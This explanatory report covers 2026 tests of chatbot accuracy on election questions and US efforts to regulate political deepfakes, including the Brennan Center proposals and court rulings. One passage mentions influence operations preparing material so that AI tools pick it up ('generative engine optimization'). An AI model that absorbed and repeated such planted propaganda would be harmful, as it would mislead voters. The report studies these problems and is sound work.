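Other groups tested chatbots on elections in 2026, and their main results ranged from no errors to a 90 percent failure rate. Much of the gap comes from what each group counted as a failure. For Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots on politics and other news. Ninety percent of the answers about elections failed, but an answer could fail for a factual error, a partisan lean or citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error, and Grok had the highest rate at nearly 52 percent, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The overall error rate is close to the Brennan Center's one in three, even though the two groups asked different questions.

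AI tools make fewer errors on simple questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on routine matters such as how to register, when the primary is and who is running. In the autumn of 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's had a factual error. In early 2026 the researchers found none. But the second round covered three states instead of six, and partway through it Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which left fewer statements that could be wrong.

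A correct answer can also leave out information a voter needs. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 89 percent of the time and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39 percent of answers. States United did not count these omissions as errors, but a voter who sees two names might reasonably conclude that only two people are running.

A later study of similar questions was less encouraging. The Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven AI products real voter questions. In the October data, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. These figures come from an NPR report that Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes. On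 voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Claude had firmly rejected the conspiracy theories in the Brennan Center's test, so a chatbot can reject false claims that elections are rigged and still make mistakes about how to vote.

The wording of a question also affects how accurately chatbots answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the day's news. Many scored above 90 percent on multiple-choice questions, but they did much worse when a question was based on a slightly false premise. Users often ask such questions because they already half believe a rumor.

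NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories, supplied by NewsGuard, that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, then put all 30 questions to six chatbots. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. NPR scored them strictly, counting muddled answers as failures along with wrong ones. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did.

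A three-quarters success rate is lower than the perfect record in the Brennan Center's study, probably because the stories were newer. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more false information when reliable sources are scarce and doubtful ones are plentiful, as they were in the Talarico case. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that influence operations now practice "generative engine optimization," preparing material so that AI tools will pick it up.

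The importance of these findings depends on how many voters rely on the answers. States United reports that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, and that 60 percent read the AI summaries above their search results. Both figures cover all subjects, so the number who ask about elections must be smaller. The summaries may deserve more attention than they get, because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot. In the NPR experiment, the summaries debunked false stories less often than the chatbots did, though Google's did better than Microsoft's. The Brennan Center's encouraging results were for chatbots and may not hold for the summaries, which more people read.

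### What Norden asks of companies

Norden wants AI companies to work with civil society groups and fact-checkers, and to send users to reliable sources for election information. He believed that Anthropic already had such a partnership with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that provides voting information. He also wants more humility from chatbots, especially on where and how to vote. For images, he wants either tools that can read every company's marks or a common standard for them. He also wants companies to plan for what a chatbot should do if a once-trusted government website starts publishing falsehoods about elections, a problem he admits he can't solve.

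Ahmed also wants companies to treat election content as a sensitive category, apply the same rules in a product's fast and slow modes, and sometimes refuse a request outright instead of making a slightly softened fake. OpenAI's changes in October show that at least some of this is practical. But broad restrictions can remove useful material. Although Google's lists of links avoided false statements, States United found that they also removed the explanations that had pointed many voters to official websites. A ban on all realistic election images would block some satire and some training material for poll workers.

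Companies object that the tests are unrealistic. Google told NPR that its questions were "rare" and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. The objection is fair for accuracy tests, because results from unusual questions may not apply to ordinary users. It is a weak defense of an image generator, because one person who requests a fake government memo can show it to thousands of others, even if most people never ask for one.

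Norden's sharpest complaint is about the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pledge that Google, Meta, OpenAI and other technology companies made at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 to counter deceptive AI election content. He told Hendrix that, as far as he could tell, the accord's website had disappeared and nobody had recently reported on how the companies were keeping their promises. He thought the companies were no longer being held to those promises because the political climate had changed.

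The accord's full title limited it to the 2024 elections, so the companies didn't break it by letting it end, but they do not seem to have replaced it. In April 2026, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology was still urging platforms to renew their 2024 commitments, in The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*. An analysis from the Munich Security Conference, which hosted the signing, attributes the negligible effect of AI disinformation in 2024 partly to company self-regulation, but also to legislation, campaign norms, voters' habits and the technology's own shortcomings. The accord may therefore deserve only a little of the credit.

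The companies kept doing some election work on their own. Meta published an election plan in February 2026, according to EconoTimes. Meta still runs an election operations center and uses C2PA and other industry signals to label AI-made material, although it has replaced its American fact-checking partners with notes written by users. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. Norden said that every major AI company his team contacted after the August study had been willing to talk.

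Outsiders can't easily judge these separate efforts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, reviewed six social media platforms before the midterms and found that the companies disclose little about how their AI features work or how they test them. Researchers have little or no access to those systems, and no American law requires the platforms to provide access or assess the risks, EconoTimes reported.

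## What laws does Norden propose for political deepfakes, and can they survive in court?

The AI Elections Accord was voluntary, and California's AI Transparency Act regulates companies that make AI tools. Norden also wants laws covering people who use those tools to deceive voters. In *States Take the Lead on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (November 2023), he suggested that Congress look to state legislatures for ideas. A month later, he and Daniel Weiner, another lawyer at the Brennan Center, published their own proposal in *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena*.

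### The 2023 scheme

Weiner and Norden begin with the reasons for regulating, because an American court will ask what a speech law is for, and the government can't ban speech merely because it is deceptive. The two reasons they find most convincing are that voters need accurate information to choose between candidates and that elections need protection from lies about how to vote or whether the count was honest. They are more cautious about rules to protect candidates and election workers from abuse, since libel law already gives victims a remedy and a broad rule could discourage fair criticism. They expect sweeping rules against deceptive political speech to be hard to defend.

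The rules would cover images, audio and video that convincingly show an event or statement that never happened. They would apply whether the fake was made with AI or ordinary editing software, and whether or not it showed a candidate. In 2023 the Republican National Committee ran an ad with AI-made scenes of a locked-down city and a war between China and Taiwan, which could mislead viewers without impersonating anyone. Rules that cover only video would miss fake audio such as the Slovak recordings, which fell outside Meta's policy on manipulated media for that reason. Weiner and Norden would leave out smaller changes, such as a synthetic background or an edit to someone's appearance.

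Weiner and Norden start from campaign finance law to decide whose speech to regulate. That law already has rules for "electioneering communications," which are paid broadcast, cable or satellite ads that refer to a candidate and reach that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. They would apply the same idea to online ads. Candidates and political action committees (PACs), which are groups whose major purpose is to influence elections, would face stricter rules than other speakers. Those rules might even cover unpaid messages on WhatsApp. Large platforms would have to keep public files showing which political ads contained deepfakes. Weiner and Norden are wary of regulating ordinary people who post their political views, because courts are most likely to hear challenges to laws that do.

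The usual remedy would be a label saying the content is artificial. A label leaves people free to speak, so it is easier to defend in court than a ban. But some viewers won't notice a label, and others can remove it before they share the video. Weiner and Norden would therefore ban fakes that mislead people about when, where or how to vote, and probably also those that show invented crimes to discredit an election. They thought broader bans on election deepfakes could also be defensible if limited to the period shortly before an election, as in Texas (30 days) and Minnesota (90 days). They wanted clear exemptions for parody and news coverage.

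### Why American courts protect political lies

The First Amendment gives its strongest protection to political speech, on the theory that people can't govern themselves without open debate. That protection extends to many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court sided with a man charged with lying about winning the Medal of Honor. The government can still punish lies that cause certain kinds of harm, as fraud and defamation do, but it can't punish a statement just for being false. Stewart and Littau (2026) found in *The Right to Lie with AI?* that *Alvarez* gives strong protection to false political speech, including deepfakes.

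A law that restricts speech because of its subject normally has to pass strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, meaning one of the highest importance, and that it is the least restrictive way to do so. The law fails if a narrower one would work or if the government could solve the problem without restricting speech.

Courts have been more willing to uphold disclosure rules in campaign finance, such as the requirement that an ad say who paid for it. The Supreme Court has reasoned that such rules don't stop anyone from speaking. Weiner and Norden relied on this reasoning when they wrote that labels would usually survive in court more easily than bans. Much of their proposal depends on whether judges will treat a deepfake label like a statement of who paid for an ad.

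### Three fakes under the scheme

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign ad in an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The fake Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire," according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Kohls labeled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label. The 2023 scheme would not require Kohls to label the video, because it is satire. Musk's post is a harder case, since some people may have taken it for a real ad. In NBC News' *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes*, Norden said Musk probably hadn't broken any state law, because the post wasn't part of an official campaign and the laws almost always had some kind of parody exception. An exemption for satire will let some deceptive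 posts through, and people who post deepfakes to deceive can always claim they were joking.

Suppose a PAC buys airtime for an unlabeled ad in which the opposing candidate, in a cloned voice, promises to abolish Social Security. The PAC would have to label the ad or withdraw it, because the scheme is aimed at speakers like PACs and the candidate never made that promise. Weiner and Norden also saw a strong case for banning some deepfakes of this kind, in which one side fabricates an opponent's words.

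A fake recording of a county clerk announcing that voting has moved to Wednesday is easier to regulate. Nobody trying to trick voters would label it, and it adds nothing to political debate. The proposal would ban it regardless of who made it or whether anyone paid to spread it. The ban would apply only if the person responsible meant to keep eligible people from voting, so a real clerk who gave the wrong date by mistake would not be breaking the law.

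### The rush of state laws

In 2019, Texas became the first state to ban deepfake videos aimed at elections, according to Axios' *Half of U.S. states seek to crack down on AI in elections* (2024). By mid-2024, 19 states had passed laws on election deepfakes. Norden published an analysis of them that summer and told NBC News the number was "quite incredible." He counted 151 state bills that year on deepfakes and other media meant to fool voters, about a quarter of all the AI bills states had introduced. Many prohibited AI-made election content unless it had a prominent label, according to Burniston's *State Regulations of A.I. in Elections* (2024).

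NBC News, which reviewed the laws alongside Norden's analysis, reported that most were broad enough to face tough challenges in court and that a few were too narrow to stop much deception. One of the broad laws, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, restricted a wide range of imitations. Norden thought people sued under such laws would have a good chance of winning on First Amendment grounds.

Other laws left gaps. Many let candidates sue opponents over unlabeled deepfakes in ads, often only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. A fake video of violence at a polling place could keep people at home, but no candidate could sue because it wouldn't show one. Some laws also required proof of "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the content was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This is much easier to prove about a rival campaign than about a prankster on social media.

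### What changed in the 2025 agenda

In October 2024 a federal judge temporarily blocked a California deepfake law that Kohls had challenged. In the Brennan Center's February 2025 agenda, Norden and four colleagues called that law "unduly broad" but still expected courts to give lawmakers much more room to require labels than to ban deepfakes. They now described labels as the best way to inform voters without unduly burdening political speech, and put less weight on banning deepfakes of candidates.

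They also wrote that a law should require a label only if the content would give a reasonable person a significantly different understanding of what happened, because labels on nearly every ad would soon become meaningless. The label could be as short as "This image has been manipulated." Campaigns and PACs would also have to label their chatbots and any automated social media accounts posing as real people. The 2023 brief contained little about automated conversations with voters.

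The agenda's proposals on voter suppression were more ambitious. Norden and his colleagues wanted Congress and the states to ban people from knowingly spreading certain deepfakes in the 60 days before an election to stop others from voting. The ban would cover false scenes of broken voting equipment, blocked or dangerous polling places, and election workers turning voters away. Affected voters and voter assistance groups could sue, which would fill the gap Norden had found in 2024. If election officials couldn't adequately correct a falsehood, the attorney general would have to do it.

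They also wanted to hold developers liable for designing an AI tool to suppress votes, even if nobody could prove the developers knew a particular answer was false. For lies told without deepfakes, they urged Congress to pass the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, which contains the kind of ban on false voting information that Norden had asked for in 2023. The bill had been in committee since 2021 without a vote, but Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia had passed similar laws.

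### What the courts have decided

In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for Kohls in *Kohls v. Bonta*, finding that California's AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. The law covered deceptive audio and video of candidates, election officials and voting equipment, and it allowed satire only with a label. Anyone who received the content could sue, even over a repost.

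Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes and mentioned the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. He ruled against the state because it had not shown that less restrictive measures, such as fact-checking, public education or existing defamation and privacy laws, would fail. He also found the law too vague. The same clip might please a candidate's supporters and offend everyone else, so a speaker can't know in advance whether it will harm the candidate's "electoral prospects." The state's own lawyer took no position on whether the law covered Kohls's video.

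The ruling supports Norden's warning about broad laws, but some of its reasoning could also be used against his own proposals. Mendez refused to apply the more lenient test from campaign finance law and held that a compulsory label on political speech must pass strict scrutiny. He objected mainly to requiring labels on jokes in letters so large that they could fill the screen. A short label on a paid ad would be less of a burden, but it would still face strict scrutiny.

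Mendez also objected that AB 2839 punished fakes that undermined confidence in an election but not equally false ones that increased it, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. Norden's proposed ban on fakes depicting invented election fraud is one-sided in the same way, although it is narrower. Mendez even faulted the law for treating candidates and broadcasters differently from other speakers. Norden's scheme makes many such distinctions, mostly to protect the press and ordinary people, and a judge could object to them too.

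The ruling is much more favorable to a ban on false voting information. Mendez suggested narrower laws that California could have written, including one limited to demonstrably false statements about matters such as the time, date, place or manner of voting. So of the three examples above, a state could most safely prohibit the clerk's recording.

Hawaii lost a similar case in January 2026. Its Act 191 made it a crime to spread an unlabeled deepfake that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot measure, in reckless disregard of the risk of harming the candidate or changing how people voted. It applied from February of each election year until the general election, much longer than the 30 or 90 days Weiner and Norden had described. On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an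 AI-made picture of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels," but held back for fear of breaking the law.

In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down the state's election deepfake law. According to The Washington Times (2026), she found that it discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech. Clay Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, presented it as the defeat of a labeling rule in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

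Both descriptions are fair, but the second is worse for Norden's proposals. Stewart and Littau concluded that the First Amendment might defeat most laws "beyond mandatory disclaimers," according to First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*. The R Street Institute likewise thought that provisions such as time limits could help disclosure laws survive. The Hawaii ruling shows that a law covering too much speech is still unconstitutional even if it lets speakers comply by adding a label. The ruling leaves open whether a modest labeling rule for paid ads could survive.

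A Montana case most closely resembles the example of the PAC's ad. Jordan Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled in favor of a PAC accused of breaking the state's new deepfake law, which she found unconstitutional. Weiner and Norden had argued that the government's interest in regulating political speech is usually strongest when the speaker is a campaign or a PAC, so this defeat damages their proposal more than a defeat over satire would.

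The California, Hawaii and Montana decisions all come from trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, the group of western states under one federal appeals court. The appeals court had already held that even a rule that only requires transparency must pass strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow these rulings. Mendez's order also protects only the people and companies that sued.

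A second California law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Mendez struck it down too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The state appealed that September, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute and the other challengers filed their answer in March 2026. They argue that the law conflicts with both the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal statute that generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. Norden's proposals rely more on labels and public ad files than on removal, so they are less exposed to this challenge.

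Minnesota's ban was still in force after several challenges. The law makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake within 90 days of an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block it because a state legislator, Mary Franson, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Musk's company X brought a separate case. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that the judge rejected X's Section 230 claim. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025) reported that the judge also found X had not shown that the law could harm it. None of these decisions settled whether the ban violates the First Amendment, so they don't yet support the view that a ban is acceptable if it applies only shortly before an election.

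### The objections and Norden's replies

FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, argues that many deepfake bills are vague or broad enough to cover protected speech. People who can't tell whether a law applies to them may stay silent, as O'Brien did in Hawaii. Norden proposes exempting satire and news and concentrating on paid ads, which would leave O'Brien free to post her pictures. That answers most of FIRE's objection, but a satirist must still trust a prosecutor or judge to recognize the satire.

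FIRE also complains that some bills define deepfakes too broadly, covering content made without AI or content that shows no identifiable person. Weiner and Norden want to cover both, because a fake made in Photoshop can be just as deceptive and a fake riot may not show anyone in particular. To keep the definition from being too broad, they would require that the content give a reasonable person a significantly different idea of what happened. That is easier to judge than the effect on a candidate's prospects, though people will disagree about heavily edited clips of real speeches.

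Another objection is that existing law already covers the worst cases. New Hampshire had no law on AI when the fake Biden calls went out, but it charged the political consultant Steve Kramer with 26 counts under older laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million under its rules on falsifying phone numbers. But a jury acquitted Kramer of the state charges in June 2025, and the FCC has no power over social media. Weiner and Norden accept that libel law may often be enough for candidates. However, it doesn't help against a false voting date, which may defame nobody, and a libel suit is too slow to undo a lie told the day before an election.

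Mendez thought that fact-checking and other speech could counter much of the harm from political deepfakes. The plaintiffs' expert had told him that X's Community Notes and its chatbot Grok were already doing this on a large scale. Community Notes may help, but Grok is a poor example because it had spread a false claim about whether Harris could appear on the ballot. Corrections also take time to reach people, which is a good reason to treat lies about voting in the last days of a campaign differently from an insulting parody posted in July.

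### Federal inaction

The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) counted 20 states with restrictions after the 2024 sessions and another 25 considering bills in 2025. Montana is among the states that have since passed laws, while Congress and federal agencies have done much less.

The group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission in 2023 to prohibit candidates from using deepfakes in certain circumstances. The commission opened a process to consider the request, but one Republican commissioner objected that such a rule would "wrongly chill" protected expression, according to a London School of Economics (LSE) blog. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule. It said its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating another campaign applied regardless of the technology used. That ban could cover some deepfakes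 of opponents, but it does not require labels.

The FCC went further within its own field, confirming in February 2024 that existing limits on robocalls with artificial voices apply to AI-made voices. A phone company involved in the fake Biden calls agreed to pay $1 million, according to Truthout's *As Election Day Nears, AI Deepfakes Are Spreading and Facing Little Oversight*. The FCC also proposed requiring broadcasters to tell audiences when a political ad uses AI, and callers to get specific consent before making AI-generated robocalls. Norden and his colleagues asked the FCC to complete the robocall rule and asked Congress to close a gap that lets campaigns make many automated calls to landlines without prior consent.

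By late 2023, members of Congress had introduced at least four bills on manipulated media in federal elections. One, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would ban some deepfakes but exempt parody. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would require labels on ads containing AI-made content. Neither has become law. Matthew Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

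Some politicians in Washington have tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California, Hawaii and Montana, however, lost to satirists and a PAC that relied on the First Amendment, which would limit a federal deepfake law in the same way.
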